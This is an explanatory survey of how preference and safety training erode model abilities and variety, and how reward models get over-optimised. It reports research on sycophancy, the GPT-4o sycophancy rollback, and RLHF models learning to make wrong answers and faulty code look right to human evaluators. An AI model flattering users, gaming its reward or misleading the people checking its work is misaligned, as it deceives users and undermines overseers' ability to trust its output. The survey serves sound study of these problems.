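The studies also differed in the purpose of the training and in what they measured. Lin and colleagues averaged models trained on preferences and compared average scores. Harmon and colleagues averaged models trained for code and reasoning, and counted individual answers that changed from right to wrong. The two studies are therefore compatible. Averaging models seems worth trying after fairly light preference training, and a developer can quickly test whether it has worked. Harmon's results are a good reason not to rely on it after heavy training.

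### Removing part of each update

Averaging corrects the weights after training. A developer can also change each update during training so that it doesn't move the weights in directions that matter for other abilities.

In the two-weight model, the output on the old task depends only on the first weight, so the direction to protect is (1, 0). The update for the new task points along (1, 1). Removing the part along (1, 0) leaves (0, 1), so only the second weight changes. Training now ends at (1, 2), which solves both tasks, even though the old task is not in the training data.

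Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, apply the same idea to language models. They take a small set of examples for each ability they want to protect and calculate the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights would most increase the model's loss on those examples. They turn these gradients into perpendicular directions of length 1, written u₁, u₂ and so on. Whenever safety training produces a gradient g, they replace it with

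g′ = g − (g · u₁)u₁ − (g · u₂)u₂ − …

Each subtracted term is the part of g that lies along a protected direction. Sun and colleagues prove that, among all directions that leave the protected losses unchanged, g′ gives the fastest local improvement in safety. The proof holds only for very small steps because the gradients change as the weights move, so they recalculated the protected directions every five steps in direct preference optimisation and every 30 in SFT.

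They used only two protected directions, one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness, with about 200 examples each. They then gave Llama and Qwen assistants further safety training on 10,000 examples. These are results for Llama 3.1 8B after SFT followed by direct preference optimisation:

| Method | Resisting harmful requests (StrongReject) | Following instructions (IFEval) | Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | General knowledge (MMLU) |
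|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 56.59 | 67.28 | 1.90 | 71.07 |
| Ordinary safety training | 99.87 | 43.25 | 0.28 | 69.00 |
| With weight averaging | 83.29 | 62.11 | 1.04 | 70.21 |
| With LoRA | 99.93 | 16.82 | 0.07 | 61.21 |
| With general data mixed in | 75.73 | 59.15 | 4.05 | 66.71 |
| With projection | 94.48 | 57.67 | 3.28 | 70.00 |

Ordinary safety training made the model very hard to misuse but lowered its instruction-following score by 24 points. Projection recovered about 14 of those points but lowered the safety score by about 5. Averaging recovered 19 points but lowered the safety score by nearly 17. LoRA did worst on all three ability tests, so training fewer weights does not necessarily preserve a model's abilities.

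The general data in this experiment was 10,000 ordinary conversations rather than pretraining text, and mixing it in badly weakened the safety training. InstructGPT had less of this problem, perhaps because random web text conflicts less directly with safety training than examples of a helpful assistant do.

Sun and colleagues also report an average gain over ten tests, which projection raised from 19.74% to 32.98% for this model. This figure makes projection look better than the individual scores do, because it averages percentage changes, which gives a test with a very low starting score a large influence. On SimpleQA, the rise from 0.28 to 3.28 is only three points, but it adds 15.8 percentage points to the average, more than the whole difference between the two methods. By the same measure, projection did slightly worse than ordinary safety training on the other nine tests combined.

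How well a model keeps an ability depends heavily on which directions are protected. When the researchers protected only helpfulness in a Qwen model, its SimpleQA score fell from 3.33 to 1.94. When they protected only truthfulness, it fell only to 3.17. A developer therefore has to know in advance which abilities to protect and have examples of them. Directions that were never updated gave no protection on SimpleQA.

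The extra calculations for projection increased the time for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes. Training with general data mixed in took 4 hours 5 minutes and used nearly six times as many tokens as projection.

### Leaving out damaging comparisons

Some preference pairs may do more harm than others. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, propose BALIGN, a method that scores each pair on three measures of risk before training and keeps only the safest.

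The effect of training on a preference pair depends first on how strongly the starting model already favours one of the two responses, measured by the average log-probability per token it gives each. If the model strongly favours the response people preferred, it has little to learn, and training on the pair mostly adds drift. If it strongly favours the rejected response, reversing that preference takes a large change to the weights.

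The second measure is the difference in length between the two responses being compared. Direct preference optimisation adds up log-probabilities over all the tokens in a response, so when one response is much longer than the other, its length can dominate the update. This makes the update larger without adding information about quality.

The third is how much the pair's vocabulary overlaps with text about the general abilities the developer wants to keep. Kim and colleagues argue that updates from similar text are more likely to interfere with what the model has already learned.

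The researchers tested each measure separately by dividing Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data into five equal groups, from lowest to highest risk, and training a Llama model on each group. For the first measure, training on the safest fifth lowered the average of five ability tests by 0.08 points, and training on the riskiest lowered it by 3.48. The riskiest fifth also taught the model less about people's preferences. Differences in length had a weaker and less regular effect, with losses of 0.38 points for the safest fifth and 2.19 for the riskiest. Overlapping vocabulary did not predict forgetting, but the model learned less from the pairs with more overlap. Its gain in matching people's preferences fell from 3.80 points in the group with the least overlap to 1.67 in the group with the most. The lack of a link to forgetting counts against the researchers' explanation for the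 third measure, though the measure is still useful for choosing which pairs to train on.

BALIGN adds the three scores together and keeps the 5% of pairs with the lowest total. Kim and colleagues compared this with training on all the pairs and on a random 5%. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points:

| Training data | Helpfulness: loss of ability | Helpfulness: gain in alignment | Harmlessness: loss of ability | Harmlessness: gain in alignment |
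|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 5.35 | 3.76 | 5.42 | 8.67 |
| Random 5% | 2.09 | 3.16 | 1.08 | 7.00 |
| Lowest-risk 5% | 0.86 | 4.61 | 0.93 | 10.82 |

The random sample shows how much protection against forgetting comes simply from training less. It contains about 2,200 of the full helpfulness set's 43,835 pairs, or 5%, so the model receives only a twentieth as many updates. On harmlessness, the random sample avoided almost as much forgetting as BALIGN did. BALIGN's selection made a bigger difference to how much the model learned, raising it from 7.00 to 10.82 points. On helpfulness, the selection both reduced forgetting and increased learning.

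Qwen2.5 7B showed the same pattern with smaller losses. After harmlessness training with all the pairs, its abilities fell by 1.49 points and its alignment improved by 8.06. The random sample led to a loss of 0.70 points and a gain of 3.46, and BALIGN led to a loss of 0.13 and a gain of 8.37.

The measure of alignment is rather weak. It is the share of unseen pairs for which the trained model gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. A model can improve on this measure without writing better responses, and no one judged what the models wrote in the main comparison. The researchers also tuned BALIGN's settings on held-out questions from the same five ability tests, so it may protect other kinds of ability less well.

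Selecting the data takes little computing, at most one pass of the starting model over the pairs. The larger drawback is that the developer throws away 95% of the comparisons. This matters little when the data is free and public, but a developer who pays people for each comparison would do better to predict which pairs are risky before anyone labels them. The developer can partly estimate length and vocabulary in advance, but the full score depends on which response people choose.

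### Putting alignment into pretraining

The methods described so far limit the damage from changing a model after pretraining. Another approach is to teach the model more of the desired behavior during pretraining, so that later training has less to change.

Ouyang and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Ngo and others, who filtered out training documents likely to lead a model to write certain harmful phrases. Models trained on the remaining text wrote less harmful text but were slightly worse at predicting language in general.

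In *Alignment Pretraining* (January 2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Adding artificial documents about well-behaved AI systems lowered the models' score on a measure of misaligned behavior from 45% to 9%, while adding documents about badly behaved systems raised it. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

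If a base model already tends to behave as people want, RLHF should reach the same quality with less drift, and less drift usually means less forgetting. This inference is reasonable, but the drop from 45% to 9% measures behavior, not how much ability a model keeps through RLHF. A direct test would apply the same RLHF to a model with the added documents and one without them until people liked both equally, then compare how much ability each had kept.

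The main disadvantage is inflexibility. A developer that changes its guidelines can collect new comparisons and repeat RLHF fairly cheaply, but may not be able to afford to repeat pretraining. Developers who start from a finished base model also can't use this approach.

### Choosing between the methods

For large models trained with RLHF, the method with the strongest evidence is mixing in pretraining text, because OpenAI tested it on a model with 175 billion parameters and had people judge the results. But that evidence dates from 2022. Most of the other evidence comes from open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and larger models can respond differently to the same training. The experiments on projection and data selection also began with finished assistants, so they show how to protect an assistant's abilities during further training, but not how those methods would have worked when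 the base model first became an assistant.

The methods act at different points, so a developer could combine several. InstructGPT combined pretraining text with a KL penalty and a running average of the policy's recent weights. The developer still has to measure the intended behavior as well as the abilities, because a method can preserve abilities by undoing the alignment.

| Method | What it needs | What it protects | What it gives up | Largest model tested |
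|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing in pretraining text | Pretraining data and about twice the training time | Abilities exercised by general text | Some truthfulness, depending on the prompt | 175 billion parameters |
| Averaging weights | The weights before and after training | Many abilities at once, if the two models are close | Often some alignment; can fail after heavy training | About 7 billion |
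| Projecting updates | Examples of each ability and about 60% more time for SFT | Mainly the abilities in the examples | Some safety gains | 8 billion |
| Selecting preference pairs | A large set of comparisons and one pass of the starting model | General abilities, partly because the model trains less | Most of the comparisons | 8 billion |
| Alignment text in pretraining | Control of pretraining and suitable documents | Possibly abilities that heavier RLHF would disturb | The freedom to change the aim cheaply | 6.9 billion |

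## When the model learns to please its judge

Mixing in pretraining text, averaging weights and the other methods for keeping abilities do not detect errors in the reward. A model can keep all its earlier abilities and still become less useful, because it has learned to score well on a slightly wrong reward model.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) showed the difference with 15 famous poems. The AI assistants tested could name the author of each poem. But when the researchers credited the same poems to the wrong poets and asked for an analysis, the assistants often repeated the mistake. One assistant could identify John Donne as the author of "Song", but named Sylvia Plath when the user did.

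That assistant had not forgotten who wrote the poem. Forgetting is the loss of an ability, while reward over-optimisation is raising the reward model's score after real quality has stopped rising. Both tend to get worse as the policy moves away from its reference model, so they can happen together, but they need different tests. Asking the assistant who wrote "Song" would show whether it had forgotten the author, but would not reveal its error about Plath.

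### True quality rises, then falls

To track over-optimisation, researchers need to measure the real quality of thousands of responses at many points in training, and human judgments would cost too much. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a reward model in place of human judges.

This "gold" model was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy for a smaller model's score and also recorded the gold score. Some experiments used PPO without a KL penalty, and others used best-of-n, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy's weights.

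With both methods, the smaller model's score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fit the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The numbers a and b depend on the method and the reward model. A larger b means that the reward model's errors use up the gain sooner. The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b). The slope of the second is a − b − b·log d, which reaches zero at d = exp(a/b − 1). These are the values of the second curve for a = 1 and b = 0.4, which are invented numbers:

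| KL divergence | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.45 |
| 9 | 3 | 1.68 |
| 20 | 4.48 | 1.79 (peak) |
| 36 | 6 | 1.70 |
| 64 | 8 | 1.35 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.79 |
| 144 | 12 | 0.07 |

A developer who watched only the reward model's score would see steady progress down the whole table. A somewhat better reward model moves the peak much further out. If b falls from 0.4 to 0.3, the peak moves from a KL divergence of 20 to 106, and the gain at the peak rises from 1.79 to 3.09. In the reinforcement learning experiments, larger reward models had a smaller b but nearly the same a.

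Noise explains part of the gap between the two scores. A response with a very high score is usually good, but the reward model's error has usually raised its score too. If true quality and the error are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, a response that scores 2 points above average is only 1 point better on average. This kind of noise slows the improvement but cannot reverse it.

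Gao and his co-authors attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length even when extra words no longer help.

The gold model makes mistakes too. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 responses was "A sponge". The best of 100 was about a tornado, which the small reward model scored higher than the sponge and the gold model scored lower. But the best of 30,000 was about a pothole, and the gold model scored it slightly above the sponge. The experiment measures how far one reward model departs from another and leaves out the mistakes people make when they judge responses.

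### When to stop

The simplest remedy is to stop training before the peak. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. It halted the policy sooner but did not improve the gold score at any given distance, though they warned that this might depend on their settings. To know when to stop, a developer needs a measure of quality separate from the reward, such as new human comparisons.

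The peak also depends on how much preference data the reward model has seen. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the gain that grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Once K passes about log M, moving further from the starting policy mostly exploits the reward model's errors. The logarithm makes extra data increasingly poor value. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%.

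They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The formula fitted well, even when random noise had reversed a third of the labels. But for the smallest reward model, log M without the square root fitted almost as well, so the evidence is stronger for diminishing returns than for the exact formula. They only selected or reweighted existing responses and did not train a policy.

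The new comparisons must differ from the old ones. When Gao's team trained a reward model four times on the same data, the gold score did not improve, but training it on four times as many distinct comparisons did improve the score substantially.

A weak KL penalty makes errors in the reward more harmful. The formula for the best policy contains the factor exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty, so overrating a response by 1 multiplies its relative probability by 2.7 at β = 1, by 7.4 at β = 0.5 and by 148 at β = 0.2. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved more generally that the shortfall from training on a flawed reward instead of the true one grows exponentially with the size of the error and with 1/β.

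Training without a separate reward model does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits direct preference optimisation and similar methods when GPT-4's judgments are used to measure quality.

Still, a weak penalty is not always harmful. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) tested penalties from 0.1 down to 0.002 in a version of direct preference optimisation that collects new responses during training. The weakest penalty gave the highest peak gold rating, at 1,122 Elo points compared with 357 for the strongest. Those policies may not have reached their peak, or their reward models may have been harder to exploit.

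Another option is to update the reference model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that periodically replacing the reference with the current policy worked better than weakening the penalty, whether at the start or gradually. The paper suggests that each new reference keeps the policy near responses that the reward model judges accurately.

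### Several reward models, and new labels

A developer can also train several reward models and average their scores. If one overrates a response and another underrates it, the errors partly cancel. Monteiro Paes and his co-authors proved that, when the errors are unbiased, a policy trained on the average approaches one trained on the true reward as the number of reward models grows.

Ensembles don't remove errors that the models share. If labellers like long answers, every reward model trained on their choices may learn to score long answers highly. The same paper cites some experiments in which ensembles reduced over-optimisation and others in which it persisted because the models made the same mistakes. Ensembles are therefore a reasonable remedy for random error but a poor one for labellers' biases.

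New labels can correct errors that appear only as the policy changes, like the endless rallies in Pong. Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate the benefit. If a and b stay the same and the distances from each round can be added together, splitting a total distance d into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds b·d·log k to the gain. In the invented example, using two rounds instead of one would raise the gain at d = 4.48 from 1.79 to 3.04.

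Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, describe how repeated rounds can instead make things worse. The policy writes the responses that the next reward model trains on, but ordinary algorithms ignore this influence and treat the reward model as fixed. If the policy finds a kind of poor response that the reward model overrates, it produces more responses of that kind, and retraining the reward model on them can reinforce the error. In small experiments, this collapse was especially likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted.

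Their remedy changes the reward for a response y to

r̃(y) = r(y) + g · I(y)

Here I(y) is how the reward model's weights would change if y counted slightly more in its training, and g is the direction of change that would most increase the policy's average reward. If new labels would show that y is overrated, and so lower the policy's future rewards, the second term is negative, which discourages the policy from producing y. The method prevented collapse in simple simulated tasks and in a test with the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2.

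The basic analysis assumes that new labels reveal true quality. If people overrate a response even more than the reward model does, the extra term could favour it. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) proposes frequently checking the policy's responses against a gold reward during training and penalising any part of the score that real quality does not support. These checks also require a trustworthy judge.

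### Length

Length is the easiest bias to trace from labeller to model. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (Kim and Seo, 2024) cites research by Singhal and others showing that human feedback tends to favour long answers. This preference is often sensible, because a fuller answer may contain more of what the user needs. It becomes a problem when a reward model learns to favour length itself and the policy keeps adding words.

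Kim and Seo tested the extreme case by rewarding only length. The reward was the number of words divided by 100, so a 300-word response earned 3 regardless of its content. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with PPO and used a 34-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. The gold score rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell for the rest of the run, which lasted up to 5,000 steps. The earlier research had found length to be a surprisingly good reward, but its training runs lasted at most 400 steps.

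A developer can remove some of the length bias from the data, as DeepSeek did for R1 by making preferred and rejected responses about equally long. Correcting for length during training is less reliable. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that a length correction changed the trade-off between drift and quality but did not remove over-optimisation, and may have made it worse. Even when longer responses no longer get higher rewards, a policy can still exploit the reward model's other errors.

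### Agreement

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear instead of what is accurate. Sharma and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in 2023 and found sycophancy in all of them. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, and it fell most in Llama 2.

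To see whether human feedback encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive. A simple statistical model predicted people's choices from these features with 71.3% accuracy. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. The effect was modest, since no feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. People also favoured truthful responses.

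The preference model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 had a similar bias. Sharma's team tested it on 266 common misconceptions and found that it scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply scored higher 45% of the time. The sycophantic replies were unusually persuasive, each the best of 4,096 attempts. Crowdworkers also preferred explained corrections overall, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

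*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how training can turn a small bias into a large one. Suppose a user states a false belief, the reference model agrees with it 20% of the time, and every agreeing response gets a reward 1 point higher than every correction. At β = 1, the best policy multiplies the odds of agreement by 2.7 and agrees 40% of the time. At β = 0.5, it agrees 65% of the time. If the reference model never agreed with the false belief, the trained model wouldn't either, because multiplying odds of zero gives zero.

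The researchers had public reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for about 30% to 40% of the prompts. Best-of-n sampling made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others. Optimising for one reward model can therefore increase some kinds of sycophancy and reduce others. Sharma's team had found similarly mixed effects with Claude 2. For example, feedback that flattered the user's own work became more common during reinforcement learning, while best-of-n sampling made the model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer.

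Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief. In the example, a penalty of exactly 1 would keep agreement at 20%. They prove that their penalty stops sycophancy from rising while changing the trained policy as little as possible, but they did not train a model with it. The method also needs a detector that identifies when a user is wrong and when a response agrees, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

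Sharma's team tried the simpler method of adding a user's request for truthful answers to the conversation that the preference model scored. Choosing responses this way produced less sycophancy than using the ordinary preference model, but a hypothetical model that always ranked truthful responses highest would have reduced it much more.

### Sycophancy before and after preference training

Preference training is not the only source of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) followed five families of open models from base model to finished assistant, using multiple-choice questions and measuring the probability each model assigned to each option.

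Base models were already influenced by claims in the prompt. Adding "I think the answer is B" made B more probable, and a professor's opinion had a larger effect than an unreliable stranger's. Further training mostly preserved this ranking of sources.

The pattern was different when the user objected to an answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". Base models mostly kept their correct answers, but the finished assistants abandoned more than half of those they had held least firmly and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly. This behavior was already present after SFT. Preference tuning then reduced it in the Tülu 3 models, but it grew at every stage in the OLMo 2 models.

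The study also shows why the rate of changed answers can mislead. A model changes its answer only if the user's claim shifts it by more than the original answer's lead. Further training made these leads much larger, so some models changed fewer answers in response to a claim in the prompt even though the claim shifted them just as much.

These are among the most detailed measurements published in 2026, but the main tests used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, so they do not show how sycophantic that year's leading assistants are. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) write in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that research on sycophancy does not test whether people perceive the responses as sycophantic.

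### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Three days later, it began to withdraw the update because the model was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's May 2 account, the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. This and several other changes had each looked beneficial to OpenAI, but it thought that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI acknowledged that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

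OpenAI's automatic tests had looked good, and so had a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead. Measuring whether users like a model is a poor way to find sycophancy, since users may like being agreed with.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be greater when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer, because that person may hold any mistaken belief the prompt expresses. This may explain why user ratings are especially risky, since ChatGPT's users rate answers to their own questions, whereas a hired labeller usually judges answers to someone else's. The GPT-4o episode fits the conjecture, but OpenAI had changed several things at once, so we cannot tell from it how much the ratings contributed.

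### Convincing wrong answers

A model can also mislead people who have no prior belief for it to agree with. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using two tasks for which they knew the right answers. In one, a 7-billion-parameter model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Evaluators with access to the passage had three minutes to decide whether the model was right. In the other, a model of the same size wrote a program, and students with Python experience had ten minutes to check it.

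The researchers trained the first model with two learned rewards. They had too few human judgments to learn a reward for programming, so they wrote one that imitated how people check code. A program scored 1 if it passed the two simplest tests available for its problem, and 0 otherwise.

| Task | Reward used in training | Rise in human approval (points) | Wrong outputs approved before (%) | Wrong outputs approved after (%) |
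|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | Learned from judgments on this task | 6.0 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Questions about a passage | Learned from general chatbot comparisons | 9.4 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programming | The two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

People approved of more outputs after training, although the share of correct outputs barely changed. The models had become better at making wrong outputs look right. On the passages, they invented more believable evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote. Evaluators checking programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, so the evaluators had not become careless.

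People might have caught more of the errors with more time, and the models were small by today's standards. But when Wen and colleagues ran the training with true correctness as the reward, the models gave more correct outputs, and their wrong ones misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

New labels and ensembles do little to fix mistakes that the judges share. The researchers also tried a method for detecting signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but on these models it did little better than chance.

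Helping the judges addresses the cause more directly. Assistant models like those Leike and his co-authors proposed could write harder tests or criticise the answer. Wen and colleagues reviewed such methods and found that few studies had tested them on subtle, misleading errors. The evidence is much better for stopping early and collecting more varied comparisons, but those remedies help most when people can recognise the better response.

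### Would a hand-written reward do better?

These failures would weaken the case for human feedback only if hand-written rewards did better on the same tasks, and most of the evidence suggests they don't. Length alone failed as a reward, and ROUGE did worse than the learned reward Stiennon et al. used for summaries. The hand-written programming reward in Wen's study misled people much as the learned ones did.

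Kim and Seo offer the best counterexample. After rewarding length alone failed, they wrote a more careful reward. For open-ended questions, they multiplied the length score by measures of how little the response repeated itself and how relevant it was to the question. For questions that called for a specific answer, they replaced length and relevance with similarity to a reference answer. The gold score then rose steadily throughout training. In tests with GPT-4 as the judge, the resulting models were competitive with models trained with good public reward models, and often better.

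So a hand-written reward can work for a general assistant, and developers could use one as a cheap baseline. Kim and Seo's formula replaces the reward model during training, but its design still depended on learned judgments of what makes a good response. They chose its parts by checking which combinations raised the scores from a gold model trained on preferences. They also used GPT-4 to sort the questions and another neural network to measure relevance.

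Wen's results support using a program to check answers where possible, as long as the policy cannot cheat the check. For requests that a program can't check, such as advice or a story, developers can still train on human feedback, but they should evaluate the model by something other than the reward used in training and give human judges enough time and help to find its mistakes.

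## Losses that accuracy scores miss

In an accuracy test, a model usually answers each question once, and the answer is marked right or wrong. The test cannot show whether a hundred people who ask for a story would all get the same one, whether the model's confidence in an answer was 60% or 99%, or whether it would refuse an innocent request that sounds dangerous. Preference training can change all three while the test score stays the same or rises. Developers want some of these changes, so a difference from the base model isn't automatically a fault.

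### Variety

Variety, which researchers usually call diversity, is how much a model's responses differ when many different responses would do. It can be measured by comparing many responses to the same prompt, or by comparing single responses to many prompts to see whether the model writes in much the same way whatever the subject. Researchers call it mode collapse when a model puts nearly all the probability on one kind of response. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that received five separate requests for a joke about coffee and told the same pun, about a coffee that got mugged, each time.

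In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) studied models built on 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and trained to summarise Reddit posts. They drew 16 summaries for each of 500 posts and measured how much the summaries varied, both for the same post and across different posts. After RLHF, summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning than after SFT, and summaries of different posts were slightly more alike. The RLHF and SFT models hardly differed in how often their summaries contradicted one another.

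With GPT-4 as the judge, the RLHF model's summaries also beat the reference summaries more often than the SFT model's did. This was true for both Reddit posts and news articles, though neither model had trained on news. Both models did worse on news, by about the same amount. In a separate comparison of models that follow instructions, RLHF held up much better than SFT on instructions with several steps. There was no clear difference in variety between those models' answers, but the measures of variety suit single sentences better than long answers.

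Kirk's team compared RLHF with SFT, so their results do not show how much variety SFT had already removed from the base model. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, a 2024 workshop paper, looked at each step and found that SFT and reward-based training affect different kinds of variety.

### Why the rarer answer stays rare

Part of the explanation lies in the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. For two responses, a and b, the rescaling cancels:

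π\*(a) / π\*(b) = [π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)] × exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β)

Suppose the reference model produces only two coffee jokes, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If both earn the same reward, the last factor is 1, and the best policy keeps the same probabilities. This holds for any β, so weakening the penalty does not make the rarer joke more likely.

If the rewards differ even slightly, as learned rewards usually do, a weak penalty magnifies the difference. At β = 0.01, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies the first joke's odds by about 22,000. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) conclude from this that the usual objective leads to collapse whatever algorithm optimises it. That conclusion is a little strong for equal rewards, because the jokes then keep their ratio of 3 to 2 and both remain common.

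Their remedy is to raise the reward for good responses that the reference model rarely gives. In the example, a bonus of β log(0.6/0.4), which is 0.41 at β = 1, makes the two jokes equally likely. In tests on language models and on a model that designs molecules, the method increased variety without lowering quality.

### Judges who like familiar text

People may not reward two equally good jokes equally. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text more when it is familiar and easy to process. Zhang's team call the resulting preference typicality bias, and they measure how typical a text is by its log-probability under a base model:

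r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

Here r_true is the real quality of the response and α is the strength of the bias. In the formula for the best policy, the second term becomes π_ref(y) raised to the power α/β. This combines with the π_ref(y) that is already there:

π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ × exp(r_true(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive bias makes γ greater than 1, which moves probability from rare responses to common ones. With γ = 3, the jokes' probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.216 and 0.064, or 0.77 and 0.23 after rescaling. With γ = 10, they become 0.98 and 0.02. With this bias, a weaker KL penalty does harm even when the jokes are equally good, because a smaller β makes γ larger.

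The researchers looked for the bias in 6,874 pairs of responses that human raters had marked as equally correct. The raters tended to give a higher score for overall helpfulness to the response that was more probable under a base model. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

We can't tell from these numbers how large γ is in practice, because they apply to the log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. For responses of 100 tokens, 0.57 would correspond to an α of about 0.006, and γ would reach 3 only if β were as low as 0.003. Some of the measured bias may also be good judgment by the raters, since equally correct responses can differ in clarity, and clear writing is often more predictable. There is good evidence that raters prefer typical text, but we don't know how much of the lost variety this explains.

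### When training overshoots

Training can also remove variety that the formula would keep. In *MaD-RL*, Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026) used SFT to teach a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to write solutions to mathematics problems in English, Chinese, Spanish, Hindi and French about equally often. They then trained it with a KL penalty and a reward for correct answers in any language. The model still came to write mostly in Chinese on one set of problems and mostly in Spanish on another.

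With a reward of 1 or 0 and a small β, the best policy multiplies each language's share by roughly the model's accuracy in that language. If the model was right 90% of the time in Spanish and 80% in Hindi, an even split would become 53% to 47%. The actual shift was much larger, probably because a language with a small early lead appears more often in the next batch and so gains more from the next update.

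Kulkarni and colleagues' method lets a developer choose the mix of languages in a model's answers. It measures each language's share of a group of answers, then adjusts each answer's reward by the target share for its language minus the observed share. If the target is 20% for each language and 8 of 16 answers are in Spanish, each Spanish answer loses 0.3, while a single Hindi answer gains about 0.14. The method can't reward a language that never appears, so supervised fine-tuning had to come first. The researchers also report some trade-off with accuracy.

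A stronger KL penalty would be simpler, but the evidence for it is mixed. In Kirk and colleagues' experiments, it reduced quality and variety. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested penalties on a very small Qwen model. On one task, a strong penalty preserved the model's original variety, and the model solved 82.5% of the problems within eight attempts. On a mathematical task, the model solved only 20.7% with the same penalty, compared with 81.6% using a method that rehearses different correct solutions found earlier in training. Korbak and colleagues argued that maximising reward itself pushes a model towards a single response. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a KL penalty opposes this pressure without removing it, and needs careful tuning.

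### Asking for more than one answer

Users can recover some variety by changing the prompt, without any training. In verbalized sampling, the user asks for, say, five jokes and the probability of each. A model that always tells its most likely joke may still write five different ones when asked for a list. In creative writing, Zhang's team found that this method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as a direct request and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's variety, which means that much of it survives training.

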